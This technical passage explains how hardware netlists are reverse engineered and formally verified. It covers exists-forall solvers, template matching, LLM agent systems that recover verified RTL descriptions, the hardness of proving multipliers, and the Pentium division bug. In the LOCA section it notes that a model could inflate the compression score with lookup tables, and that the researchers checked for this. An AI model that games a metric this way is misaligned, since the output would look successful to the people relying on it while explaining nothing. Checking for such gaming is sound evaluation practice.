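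A plain miter can't determine whether some setting of the control wires y makes the module compute the target operation. It would treat y as one more input, and the solver would report a difference as soon as it tried a setting for another operation, such as subtraction. Checking even one setting is a full equivalence problem, because the module has to be correct for all 65,536 pairs of operands. Proving that no setting works requires a counterexample for every setting, and the number of settings doubles with each control wire. So neither a yes nor a no has an obvious short certificate. Such exists-forall problems are one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe that this makes them harder in the worst case.

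With two control wires, a program could check four miters, one for each setting of the wires, but with many wires it needs to rule out settings in bulk. The usual method alternates between two solvers. The first proposes a setting that hasn't been ruled out, and the second looks for a pair of operands on which that setting gives the wrong result. If it finds one, the first solver rules out every setting that gives a wrong result on that pair.

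Imagine a simplified unit with two control wires:

| Control setting | Operation | Result for a = 5, b = 3 | Result for a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | a + b | 8 | 2 |
| 01 | a − b | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | a rotated left by one bit | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | −a | 251 | 255 |

Suppose the first solver proposes 01 and the second returns a = 5 and b = 3. The correct sum is 8, which eliminates subtraction, rotation and negation. The first solver must now propose 00, and the second proves that it works for every pair. If the second solver had returned a = 1 and b = 1 instead, rotation would have remained possible, since rotating 1 to the left also gives 2, and the search might have needed another round.

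Subramanyan and colleagues used this kind of matching to identify the 8051's arithmetic unit. They learned which operations to look for and how wide the operands were from the processor's published instruction set. They note that a general detector for arithmetic units is hard to write because these details vary between designs.

A match also gives the control setting, so the analyst learns how the rest of the processor could trigger an addition. But the proof covers only that setting. Showing that the processor ever uses it would require a separate proof about the logic that drives the control wires.

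### When the order of the wires is unknown

The 8051 search assumes that the bits of each word are already in the right order. Often an analyst knows only that a group of wires forms a number. The bits of two 8-bit operands and their 8-bit result can be ordered in about 6.6 × 10^13 ways.

Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues (2014), in *Template-based circuit understanding*, treat the wire order as another unknown for the solver to find. The analyst writes a template listing the groups of wires, the control wires and the functions to look for. A template might state that the circuit adds under one control setting and compares its operands under another. The solver then searches for control settings and wire orders that make the template true for all operand values. The paper calls the result conditional equivalence because it holds only under the control settings the solver finds. Under other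 settings, the circuit may do something else or nothing recognizable.

Counting how many outputs each wire can affect eliminates many orders in advance. Fixing the control wires can reduce this count but not increase it, so a wire that affects only three outputs can't be the lowest bit of an 8-bit operand, because that bit affects all eight bits of the sum. These counts let the solver solve many problems that it otherwise couldn't finish within an hour.

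The choice of solver mattered even more. Gascón and colleagues tested 40 problems, half of which had a solution. Of three general-purpose solvers for exists-forall formulas, one solved three problems and the other two solved none. The three included DepQBF, which Subramanyan and colleagues had used in their tool. Yices, a solver that works on whole words, solved 37 after Gascón and colleagues added the two-solver loop and changed its default guess. The default was that a given wire did not belong in a given position, which rules out very little. They changed it to guess that the wire did belong there, which fixes the wire and excludes it from every other position.

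Templates also help when no library contains the right module. One test circuit, with 120 components and 30 inputs, contained a 22-bit counter that restarts after 3,145,728 steps and has extra inputs to reset or hold it. The counter takes fewer than ten lines of hardware code to describe, but nobody would have thought to put it in a library.

### Simulating before proving

A filter that needs less computation can find the wire order before any proof starts. In *Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering*, Soeken, Sterin and colleagues (2015) look for a known component inside a larger block that may also contain unrelated logic. They simulate the block with simple inputs, mainly those with one or two wires set to 1.

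For an adder, these inputs reveal the order almost directly. If bit 3 of either operand is the only input bit set to 1, the sum is 8, so only bit 3 of the output is 1. If those two bits are the only ones set to 1, the sum is 16, so only bit 4 of the output is 1. A program can repeat this test to pair up the operand bits and put the positions in order. It can't tell which bit of a pair belongs to which operand, but swapping the two doesn't change the sum.

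Soeken and colleagues avoid writing such rules for each component by comparing a graph of the component with a graph of the block. Each graph connects every simulated input pattern to the input wires it sets to 1 and the output wires that become 1. The block can contain the component only if the component's graph appears inside the block's graph. An equivalence checker still has to confirm any match, because the graphs cover only the simulated patterns. For the largest blocks, with 320 inputs, they simulate 51,361 of the 2^320 possible patterns.

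The confirmation step is necessary. In early trials, the program made several wrong matches for multipliers, because patterns that set a single input to 1 always give a product of 0 and so carry almost no information. After Soeken and colleagues added patterns in which all inputs but one are 1, every match was correct. The equivalence checks took less than a second for every component except multipliers, for which the researchers compared the wire names by hand.

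They also tried testing every setting of the control wires in turn. This took 6.9 seconds for one operation of a unit with two control wires, compared with 361.3 seconds for Gascón and colleagues' method. On a circuit with 34 control wires, which have about 17 billion settings, testing every setting reached the one-hour limit, while the exists-forall method took 35.5 seconds.

### How much of a chip gets a name

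Subramanyan and colleagues measure coverage, the percentage of gates that belong to at least one identified module. Coverage ranged from just over 45% to 93% across eight designs. The highest figure was for a 16-bit processor made up largely of repeated bit slices. Small designs scored lower because a greater share of their gates belongs to irregular control logic, which seldom matches anything in a library. The tool took at most a little over three minutes on each design.

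Different searches often find modules that share gates. For example, a multiplexer found by one search may be part of a register file found by another. The tool can produce tens of thousands of overlapping candidates, so it uses an optimization program to choose candidates that don't overlap and together cover as many gates as possible. The program can drop some slices of a multiplexer and keep the rest.

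The largest test was a commercial-scale chip with 375,090 combinational elements, which are gates and similar parts without memory. Many of these, such as buffers and pairs of inverters that cancel out, were there only for electrical reasons, and removing them left 168,730. The searches for counters and shift registers still ran out of time on the whole chip, so the researchers divided it into its seven main parts by following the seven reset signals listed in the datasheet. The tool then covered 68% of the remaining elements in a little over two hours. It found one structure of more than 12,000 gates, which reads image data for a display, only because the researchers wrote a search specifically for it.

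Coverage varies about as widely in later work on FPGAs, which are chips whose users configure small look-up tables instead of relying on fixed gates. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) reports coverage of 34% to 100%.

An analyst can have high coverage of a chip and still not understand it. For the 8051, the shorter 2013 paper lists 539 decoders, 407 multiplexers and only eight adders or subtractors, with coverage of 70%. This list is far easier to search than 8,093 gates and can help an analyst spot hidden malicious logic, but the analyst still has to work out what most of the decoders are for.

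### Inputs that never occur

The SAT and BDD checks above treat the flip-flops that feed a module as free inputs. A successful proof is still valid, but the checker may reject a correct description because of a combination of flip-flop values that never occurs, as with the adders' internal signals.

The 22-bit counter, for example, has 4,194,304 possible flip-flop patterns, but after a reset it reaches only the numbers from 0 to 3,145,727. Suppose the netlist returns to 0 when the count *equals* 3,145,727, and an analyst's description returns to 0 when the count is *at least* 3,145,727. The two can differ only on patterns that the counter never reaches, but a checker that treats the flip-flops as free inputs will still report one of these patterns as a counterexample.

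The care set here is the set of numbers from 0 to 3,145,727. To use it, the analyst must prove that the counter never leaves it, which takes two steps:

1. After a reset the count is 0, which is in the care set.
2. If the count is in the care set now, it will also be there after the next clock cycle, because the counter either holds its value, adds one or returns to 0.

A condition that passes both steps is an invariant. The checker can then compare the two descriptions only on the patterns that satisfy it. For the proof to succeed, the invariant must include every reachable pattern and exclude every pattern on which the descriptions differ. It can also include unreachable patterns on which they agree.

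Finding a suitable invariant can be much harder than comparing two pieces of logic, because the invariant may depend on the whole design. Simulation can't replace the invariant, since a circuit with a 64-bit counter may need 2^64 cycles to reach some of its states. The result also depends on what the module is connected to. If another chip could load any number into the counter, the analyst's description would no longer be correct.

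### Language models as guessers

The tools described so far can propose only modules that somebody has put into a library or template, whereas language models can propose descriptions without one. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* combines language models with an equivalence checker in a system called LOCA ("logic cone attack"). LOCA groups flip-flops that seem to belong together, such as the bits of one register, and extracts all the logic that determines their next values. It then gives each piece to a separate model and asks for compact code.

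The checker normally treats the registers that feed a piece as free inputs. If a rewrite is correct only for reachable states, LOCA compares the two versions from a reset onwards. When a proof fails, the model receives the counterexample and can retry up to twice. If it still fails, LOCA keeps the original gates. Other agents then combine the pieces and remove repeated logic, with a new proof after every change.

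The study compared LOCA with whole-netlist prompting, in which a model receives all the gates at once. An attempt succeeded only if its output was proven equivalent to the netlist and was substantially shorter. In the main test, each pairing of a model with a design counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded. The results for the five designs not used in developing LOCA give the success rate of individual attempts.

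| Test | LOCA | Whole-netlist prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, model–design pairs | 17 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| New designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20 of 25 attempts | 20 of 50 |
| New designs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 of 15 attempts | 36 of 50 |
| New designs, GPT-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 attempts | 34 of 50 |

LOCA's advantage was smaller on the new designs with the two stronger models, which often succeeded without it. Access to a checker alone doesn't explain the advantage. On seven designs, Haiku succeeded in only three of 21 sessions when it had the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to a typical LOCA run's. LOCA succeeded in 62 of 70 runs.

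The researchers rechecked 152 of LOCA's successes with other proof methods, which confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five. The designs were small compared with a commercial chip. The largest that LOCA's final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it recovered that design in one of four runs.

### Equivalent descriptions that explain nothing

LOCA's definition of success needs a second condition because a model could copy the netlist gate by gate. The copy would pass every equivalence check and tell the analyst nothing new. LOCA therefore measures how many Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) the new description has removed:

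R = 1 − (operators in the description) / (operators in the netlist)

A gate-by-gate copy has R = 0%. A 4-bit counter that adds one in every cycle takes one NOT, three XORs and two ANDs at gate level. The description "count + 1" uses none of these six operators, so it has R = 100%. In the study, a proven description counts as a success if R is above 60%. LOCA had the highest success rate at every threshold from 30% to 80%.

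A model could score R = 100% by writing a table that lists the output for every input, because the table would contain no Boolean operators, but it would explain even less than the gates. The models were not given the measure, and the researchers checked that tables and similar constructs hadn't replaced much of the logic. When they counted every kind of operator, LOCA still succeeded on 17 pairs, compared with eight for whole-netlist prompting.

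Many descriptions passed the proof but compressed very little. On b10, a small controller with 111 gates, Haiku's best proven description had R = 27% and GPT's had R = 96%, although both compute exactly the same function. The way LOCA divides the netlist had a similar effect. When the researchers used two standard methods for dividing graphs instead of grouping related flip-flops, all 12 runs produced proven code, but R never exceeded 30%. If a cut splits a register, a model can still describe each side correctly, but neither description is likely to mention the register.

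To test whether compression helps a reader, the researchers took 42 versions of another controller, all proven equivalent, and asked Haiku to answer 19 questions about the controller's behavior. Haiku answered 44% correctly when R was below 20%, and 82% to 87% when R was 40% or more. It scored 79% on the original designer's code. The test used one model and one design, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others. Equivalence can't explain the difference in scores, because all 42 versions were equivalent.

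A compact description can also be wrong about the chip. Some manufacturers disguise their gates so that, for example, an AND looks like an OR under a microscope. An analyst must then guess what each type of gate does, and any proof applies to the chip only if the guess is right. For one design with 43 gates, simulation left 379 possible guesses. The researchers had Sonnet write code from the correct guess and eight others. The correct guess gave the most compact code, but only narrowly, and wrong guesses also produced compact code.

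The proof does not check names. In one recovered design, a model named three registers "lanes", "phase" and "chain". These names make the code much easier to read and may well match what the designer intended. But an equivalence checker compares only behavior, so the proof would still pass if the model had swapped the names.

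## Multipliers, where Boolean proofs stall

A multiplier must output a × b for all n-bit numbers a and b. This specification is as short and exact as an adder's, but proving that a circuit meets it is much harder. Both methods that worked for 64-bit adders can fail on multipliers of only 16 bits, even though a multiplier is an ordinary circuit of ANDs, ORs and XORs.

### Many ways to add up the same columns

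Most multipliers follow the long multiplication taught in school. The circuit computes a partial product aᵢ AND bⱼ, worth 2^(i+j), for every pair of input bits and places it in column i + j. It then adds each column and passes carries to the left. A 64-bit multiplier has 4,096 partial products, with 64 of them in its fullest column.

Multiplier designs differ mainly in how they add the partial products. An array multiplier adds one row after another through a grid of full adders. A Wallace tree combines rows three at a time, in parallel, until two are left, then adds those with a fast adder. Booth encoding changes the partial products by handling several bits of one number at once. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways to form the partial products, five ways to combine them and nine final adders, which makes 90 combinations.

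These choices leave SAT sweeping with little to match. With four rows, for example, one design might compute r₁ + r₂, add r₃ and then add r₄, while another computes r₁ + r₂ and r₃ + r₄ separately and adds the results. The only intermediate sum they share is r₁ + r₂. With 64 rows, two designs may have almost nothing in common between the partial products and the output.

### Why the decision diagrams explode

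BDDs don't depend on internal matches, but for multipliers they are too large to build. Bryant proved in 1991 that any BDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers has at least 2^(n/8) nodes. The middle bit is bit n − 1, where bit 0 is the lowest. The bound holds for every variable order. It also holds for every correct multiplier, because for a given order the size of a reduced BDD depends only on the function.

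The argument reduces multiplication to addition with a bad variable order. If b contains only two 1s, a × b is the sum of two shifted copies of a. For example, 11 × 5 = 11 + 44, because 5 is 101 in binary. The distance between the two 1s determines which bits of a are added in the same column. An adder's diagram stays small if the order keeps bits from the same column together, but here those bits change with b, so no order works for every b.

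The diagram tests half of a's bits first (the "early" bits) and the other half afterwards (the "late" bits). At least n²/8 pairs combine a bit from the lower half of a with one from the upper half, where one of the two is early and the other late. Fewer than n shifts are possible, so some shift must put at least n/8 of these pairs into shared columns. With that shift and suitable constants elsewhere, the middle bit is the carry from adding the early bits in these pairs to the late bits. The diagram must therefore distinguish all 2^(n/8) settings of those early bits before it tests any late ones.

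Woelfel (2000), in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, raised the lower bound to 2^(n/2)/96:

| Length of each number | Bryant's bound | Woelfel's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 256 nodes | about 45 million nodes |
| 128 bits | 65,536 nodes | about 1.9 × 10^17 nodes |

At one byte per node, the diagram for 128-bit numbers would take at least 190 petabytes, and it could be far larger. Woelfel's upper bound for n-bit numbers is (7/3) × 2^(4n/3) nodes, which is about 10^26 for 64-bit numbers.

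Burch found a partial way round this in 1991. If a program gives the same input bit a new variable for each slice of the output, the diagrams for a multiplier grow only polynomially. But equal functions can then have different diagrams, so the program needs another way to compare them. In *Split-BDD Multiplier Verification Benchmarks* (2025), Biere, Konrad and colleagues used SAT solvers for this comparison. They started with 252 optimized multipliers of 16 to 48 bits. Many of the diagrams still outgrew 60 GB of memory, and the rest yielded only 27 distinct SAT problems. Kissat solved ten of them within an hour, and MiniSat, a solver about twenty years old, solved the same ten slightly faster.

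### Short proofs that solvers miss

When a SAT solver works on the multipliers directly, the obstacle is the search rather than the size of the formula, which grows only with the square of n. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2018) cites Armin Biere as reporting in 2016 that no known technique could prove from the clauses that xy = yx or (xy)z = x(yz) for numbers longer than 16 bits, or that x(y + z) = xy + xz for numbers longer than 12 bits. The problem is easier when one factor is a known constant, like a weight in a trained neural network, because the arithmetic becomes linear.

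Ten years of better solvers have not removed the difficulty. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of SAT problems. The new solvers were on average five times as fast as the baseline, the best of four competition winners, including the time to check their answers. One family compares pairs of multipliers, commonly of 16 bits, and neither the solver written for it nor the baseline solved any of its four test problems.

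A solver might fail because every proof is too long, or because it never finds a short one. To tell these apart, researchers study the kind of proof that solvers produce. The dominant type of solver derives new clauses by a rule called resolution. For example, "x OR y" and "(NOT x) OR z" together imply "y OR z". When the solver reports that no solution exists, the record of its run gives a resolution proof roughly as long as the run. If the shortest resolution proof is enormous, better guessing cannot make the solver fast.

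Biere conjectured in 2016 that, for multiplier circuits, even xy = yx needed exponentially long resolution proofs. Beame and Liew disproved this. For array and Booth multipliers, they constructed proofs of every degree-two identity, including xy = yx and x(y + z) = xy + xz, with length polynomial in the bit width n. For Wallace trees, their proofs have length n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method reduces each identity to a contradiction within a narrow strip of neighbouring columns.

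The identity x(y + z) = xy + xz is particularly useful because it can replace a reference multiplier, so an engineer needs to trust only an adder. If a circuit satisfies this identity and x × 1 = x, then x × 3 must equal x × (1 + 1 + 1) = x + x + x, and the same reasoning determines every other product.

The short proofs exist, but solvers don't find them. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, reports that solvers failed in later experiments even with substantial guidance. The proofs are also short only in a relative sense, since the best known bound on their length is proportional to n⁶ log n. This is about 4 × 10^11 at n = 64, and each doubling of n multiplies it by more than 64. Liew conjectures that nobody can improve on this growth rate. If so, the proofs will stay impractical at ordinary values of n, even for a solver that could find them.

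### A proof that cannot be short

Until October 2026, nobody had ruled out short resolution proofs for any natural statement about multiplication, except for proofs that must eliminate variables in a restricted order. Liew then proved that every resolution proof of (xy)z = x(yz) needs at least 2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4)) steps, where Ω hides a constant factor. The bound holds for array multipliers and standard Wallace trees.

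Liew's proof builds a matching puzzle into the multipliers. The puzzle has m + 1 objects on one side, m on the other, and a list of allowed pairs. A solution would put every object in exactly one pair, which is impossible because the sides have different sizes. Itsykson, Slabodkin and Sokolov had already shown that, for suitable lists of pairs, resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove that no solution exists.

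Liew embeds the puzzle by fixing x, z and most of y, leaving one bit of y free for each allowed pair. Liew spaces the 1s in x and z so that certain columns of xy and yz count how many chosen pairs contain each object. Requiring every count to be 1 gives the rules of the puzzle. One column then adds up to m in (xy)z and to m + 1 in x(yz), so a solution to the puzzle would make the two products differ. Fixing variables never lengthens a resolution proof, so a short resolution proof that the products always agree would give a short resolution proof that the puzzle has no solution, and no such short proof exists.

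Liew credits the language model GPT-5.6 Sol with the main ideas and the core proof. Claude Fable 5.1 translated the main theorems into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Liew warns that the definitions in the translation could still contain errors.

The theorem describes how proof length grows with n but gives no useful bound at practical sizes. At n = 64, (n/log n)^(1/4) is about 1.8, so if the hidden constant were 1, the lower bound would be fewer than four steps. The theorem also doesn't cover Booth multipliers. The formula for (xy)z = x(yz) contains four multipliers, so the theorem doesn't imply that comparing two multipliers needs a long proof.

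It also applies only to resolution and some related systems that reason with small logical formulas. A person proves (xy)z = x(yz) in one line by treating x, y and z as numbers. This suggests using proofs that can also work with numbers.

### Gates as arithmetic

The algebraic method treats 0 and 1 as integers and writes each gate as a polynomial:

| Gate | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
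| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |

Since a is 0 or 1, a program can also replace a² with a wherever it appears.

A half adder adds two bits. Its sum bit is s = a XOR b, and its carry is c = a AND b. In polynomials, s = a + b − 2ab and c = ab. The carry is worth twice as much as the sum bit, so the half adder's output has the value

s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b.

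The two products cancel. This one line covers all four inputs, and it describes the half adder as a component that preserves a total.

A 2-bit multiplier needs two half adders. Its lowest output is s₀ = a₀b₀. One half adder adds a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, which gives s₁ and a carry c. The other adds a₁b₁ and c, which gives s₂ and s₃. The specification requires

s₀ + 2s₁ + 4s₂ + 8s₃ = (a₀ + 2a₁)(b₀ + 2b₁).

The program starts with the left side and works back towards the inputs:

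1. Since s₂ + 2s₃ = a₁b₁ + c, it replaces 4s₂ + 8s₃ with 4a₁b₁ + 4c.
2. Since s₁ + 2c = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, it replaces 2s₁ + 4c with 2a₀b₁ + 2a₁b₀.
3. It replaces s₀ with a₀b₀.

The result is a₀b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 4a₁b₁, and multiplying out the right side gives the same polynomial. The difference is zero, so the multiplier is correct on all 16 inputs.

To compare two designs, the program subtracts one output polynomial from the other and reduces the difference in the same way. Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024) explain in *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs* that a circuit meets its specification if and only if the fully reduced difference is zero. The test gives a definite answer because, once all squares are gone, each function of the input bits has only one polynomial. BDDs are useful because they have a similar property.

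Algebraic programs do much better than SAT solvers on multipliers with a clear structure. By 2018, according to Beame and Liew, an algebraic program could verify 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit multipliers in under two hours. But someone had to separate the multiplier from the rest of the circuit first, because algebraic programs handle ordinary control logic far worse than SAT solvers do.

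### What makes the polynomials blow up

The reduction stays small because the products in a half adder cancel at once. If the program replaces s₂ without s₃, a term −8a₁b₁c remains. Later substitutions expand c inside that term, and every sum they introduce multiplies the number of terms. The number grows especially fast with XOR gates, because the XOR of k bits has 2^k − 1 terms. Two bits give three terms, three bits give seven, and 20 bits give more than a million.

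Good programs avoid this by finding each half adder or full adder and replacing its outputs together. Synthesis makes these adders hard to find by merging logic across their boundaries. The cancellation must still happen eventually, since the function hasn't changed, but the polynomial may outgrow the computer's memory first. Kaufmann and Berthomieu cite intermediate results with more than a million terms for 16-bit multipliers.

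*ReVEAL* uses a SAT-based checker to compare the optimized circuit, without reducing it, with a textbook multiplier of the same architecture. An algebraic tool has verified the textbook multiplier in advance. To identify the architecture, a graph neural network uses the logic behind the lowest and highest output bits to predict how the designer combined rows and which final adder they used. A simpler test of the wiring detects Booth encoding.

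With this help, the checker handled 128-bit multipliers in 0.69 seconds to about 82 minutes. A wrong guess can only make the checker take longer. SAT solvers can fail on 16-bit multipliers with different architectures, but they can handle 128-bit multipliers when the architectures match, because matching architectures share many internal signals.

### Thirty netlists proved

A real module may combine several products with additions, comparisons and control logic, so one method is seldom enough. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that combines methods, using 30 netlists from a 2022 chip-design contest. The netlists have no memory and average 6,913 gates. A language model directs analysis tools to recover a short arithmetic description of each netlist, and separate programs then check that description.

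The system recovered and proved a description for all 30 netlists. Direct equivalence checking was enough for 15. Six needed the algebraic method, and nine needed a combination of the two.

The combined proofs work like SAT sweeping, but an internal match can be a whole arithmetic expression. Suppose a circuit multiplies a by b and then compares the product with another number. The language model proposes that a group of wires carries a × b, and the algebraic checker proves it. The system then replaces both those wires and the expression a × b in the description with the same new input t. A logic checker proves that the remaining parts agree for every value of t. They therefore agree when t is a × b, so the full circuit matches the description. This completes the proof without the logic checker processing any multiplication.

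This division of work suits the strengths of each method. Logic checkers work directly on bits, while algebra handles the product as a number but can work poorly when later logic, such as a comparison, uses its individual bits. Liew mentions an earlier proof that a standard algebraic proof system needs exponentially many terms to derive the equality of two numbers' bits from the equality of the numbers.

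The largest netlist, test22, has 91,584 gates, 69 output bits and 830 input bits, which allow about 10^250 possible inputs. The recovered description is a sum of 13 products, with 13 multiplications and 12 additions. The algebraic method needs to find adders, which the netlist's optimized gates hide, and a SAT solver needs gates to match, which the description doesn't have.

The system therefore built a third circuit between them. It kept the early part of the netlist unchanged and rebuilt the final summation as a network of adders with explicit sum and carry signals. Two proofs completed the comparison:

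| Comparison | Method | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Netlist and intermediate circuit | Equivalence checking | They share most of their gates |
| Intermediate circuit and description | Algebra | The sums and carries are explicit, so their products cancel |

If the netlist equals the intermediate circuit and the intermediate circuit equals the description, the netlist equals the description. With only approximate agreement, this reasoning would fail unless the errors from each step were added up.

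The choice of intermediate circuit made the proof possible. A SAT solver works with clauses, which don't indicate that a group of wires carries a product or that two gates form a half adder. Someone who knows this structure can use it to split one infeasible proof into several short ones.

### When the checker runs out of time

The checker in *RTLREX* returns one of three results: equivalent, not equivalent or unknown. It returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit or if two of its engines give conflicting results. An earlier recovery tool, WolFEx, returned "true" if it had found no counterexample when time ran out. Tang and colleagues object that this doesn't establish equivalence.

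When a solver times out on a multiplier, the timeout is little evidence of whether the multiplier is correct. If a 64-bit multiplier gives the wrong product for only one pair of inputs, a solver may search for an hour and stop without finding that pair. Solvers are also known to time out on correct multipliers.

Descriptions that are almost correct occur in practice. For one netlist, test27, the language model first treated an internal sum as an ordinary positive number. The circuit stores it as a signed ten-bit number, so 511 stays 511 but 512 becomes −512. After the description failed the equivalence check, the model tested values around this boundary and corrected the mistake.

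The common checking procedure gave each engine a minute or two at most and limited polynomials to 100,000 terms. It certified 18 of the 30 final descriptions. The other 12 needed special proof plans or higher limits, such as a million terms for a netlist called test04. All 12 were equivalent, so a tool that counted timeouts as successes would have given the right answers here, but without proof. It would also have accepted a description with a rare enough error.

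These plans depend on the circuit having arithmetic structure. In a separate test with 100 truth tables of 8 to 16 input bits, the system found a description in terms of whole numbers or similar units for 80. For the other 20 it produced only Boolean logic on single bits. It could still prove those 20 correct by trying every possible input, since each table has at most 65,536. For a function with 830 input bits and no recognizable arithmetic, it could neither try every input nor use algebra to split the proof into manageable steps.

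## Circuits that differ on almost no inputs

When a proof attempt runs out of time, the obvious fallback is to run both circuits on random inputs and see whether they ever disagree. This takes little compute and catches most mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the remaining differences could be, and on who chooses the inputs once the chip is in use.

### What random tests can rule out

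Suppose two circuits differ on a fraction p of their inputs. One random test misses the difference with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 1% when pN is about 4.6. A 99% chance of catching the difference therefore requires about 4.6/p tests.

If p is 10^−6, the engineer needs 4.6 million tests, which a computer can run almost at once. If a 64-bit adder gives the wrong sum for only one pair of operands, p is 2^−128 and the engineer needs about 1.6 × 10^39 tests. At a billion per second, they would take 5 × 10^22 years. Trying every input once would be quicker, because random tests repeat some inputs, and it would also be a proof.

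If N random tests find no difference, the engineer can rule out disagreement rates above 4.6/N with 99% confidence. A year of testing at a billion tests per second would lower this limit to about 1.5 × 10^−16. But with 2^128 possible inputs, the adder could still be wrong for up to about 5 × 10^22 of them.

### The Pentium division fault

Around May 1994, Intel found through testing that its new Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441.

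The Pentium divides in base 4. At each step it picks a quotient digit from −2 to 2, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. It looks up the digit in a table with 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. The digit may be slightly off, because the next one can correct it. In base 10, for example, a quotient of 29 could come out as a 3 followed by a −1, since 30 − 1 = 29.

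Five entries in the Pentium's division table held 0 when they should have held 2, and later digits can't correct an error that large. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) works through a case in which the divisor is close to 9/8 and the remainder is close to 3. With the correct digit, 2, the chip subtracts 9/4, which leaves 3/4, and multiplies by 4 to get 3 again. With a 0, it subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4 to get 12. The register can hold only values from −8 to 8, so 12 turns into −4 and the rest of the quotient is wrong.

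Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy the five entries into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors of a faulty Pentium and gives a different explanation. The designers put 0 in the entries that a division was supposed never to reach, but somebody miscalculated the boundary between those entries and the ones a division can use. As a result, 16 entries are missing along that boundary, though 11 of the omissions are harmless. Pratt had suspected the same mistake in 1995.

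If this explanation is right, the designers had the wrong care set, because they treated five reachable entries as unreachable and the contents of those entries didn't seem to matter. Intel's engineers repaired the table by putting 2 in all the unused entries, so they no longer needed to know exactly where the reachable entries ended. This also simplified the table's logic from 112 rows to 74.

### One fault, many error rates

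A division can reach one of the five entries only if the divisor has a particular pattern of leading bits followed by a long run of 1s. Such divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of these numbers times a power of two. Random bit patterns seldom have this form. Gwennap reports in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) that about one in nine billion random operand pairs gives a wrong quotient, which agrees with more than a trillion test cases run by Intel.

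By the sampling rule, a 99% chance of catching the fault takes about 40 billion random divisions. On Pratt's figures, a Pentium could do these in a little under six hours. Before a chip exists, however, engineers have to simulate it, which is far slower. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that all the simulation Intel ran on a server farm before manufacturing the Core i7 amounted to no more than a few minutes of running the real chip.

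Ordinary decimal arithmetic produces dangerous divisors much more often than random bits do. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3 on a computer, because neither number has an exact binary form. IBM Research (1994) simulated sums and quotients of simple decimal numbers and estimated that about one result in 1,000 was a dangerous divisor. Such a divisor gives a wrong quotient for about one numerator in 100,000, so overall one division in 100 million is wrong.

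Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days for a spreadsheet user. IBM's higher estimate of the error rate per division explains a factor of about 90 in the difference. The rest comes from the assumed number of divisions per day, which was 1,000 for Intel and 4.2 million for IBM.

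Gwennap calls IBM's error rate "an extreme upper bound", because most everyday operands are whole numbers, which can't trigger the fault directly. He also points out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates. But Pratt found still higher rates on other kinds of data:

| Operands | Rate of wrong quotients |
|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion |
| Results of simple decimal arithmetic (IBM Research) | 1 in 100 million |
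| Results of random arithmetic starting from the number 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 |

All four rates are for the same fault, but the last row counts only relative errors of at least one in a million. For example, a faulty Pentium computes 4.999999/14.999999 as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329.

### What Intel changed

Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. In December 1994, after IBM had stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip. This cost $475 million, although *Intel's $475 million error* suggests that Nicely was the only person who noticed the fault in actual use.

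Pratt drew two lessons for engineers. Tests meant to exercise every reachable part of a design will miss any part its designers wrongly believe is unreachable. And a hand-checked proof can be worse than none, because it makes a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary.

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both at Intel, date the company's focus on formal verification of arithmetic to this fault. The Core i7 project went furthest in replacing tests with proofs, using proof as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. A single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible operand pairs, too many to test one by one. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that the work took about 20 person-years, with a team only slightly larger than usual for testing such a cluster.

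Three bugs in the cluster still reached the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and none of them contradicted a completed proof. One involved a signal that the specification had left unspecified and that turned out to matter. Another was in logic that the team hadn't yet verified. In the third case, the cluster followed its agreed protocol with the rest of the processor, but the protocol was wrong.

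The proofs also relied on assumptions about the signals the cluster would receive. These assumptions defined the care sets, and the engineers tested them by turning them into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip. They corrected many of the assumptions as a result.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

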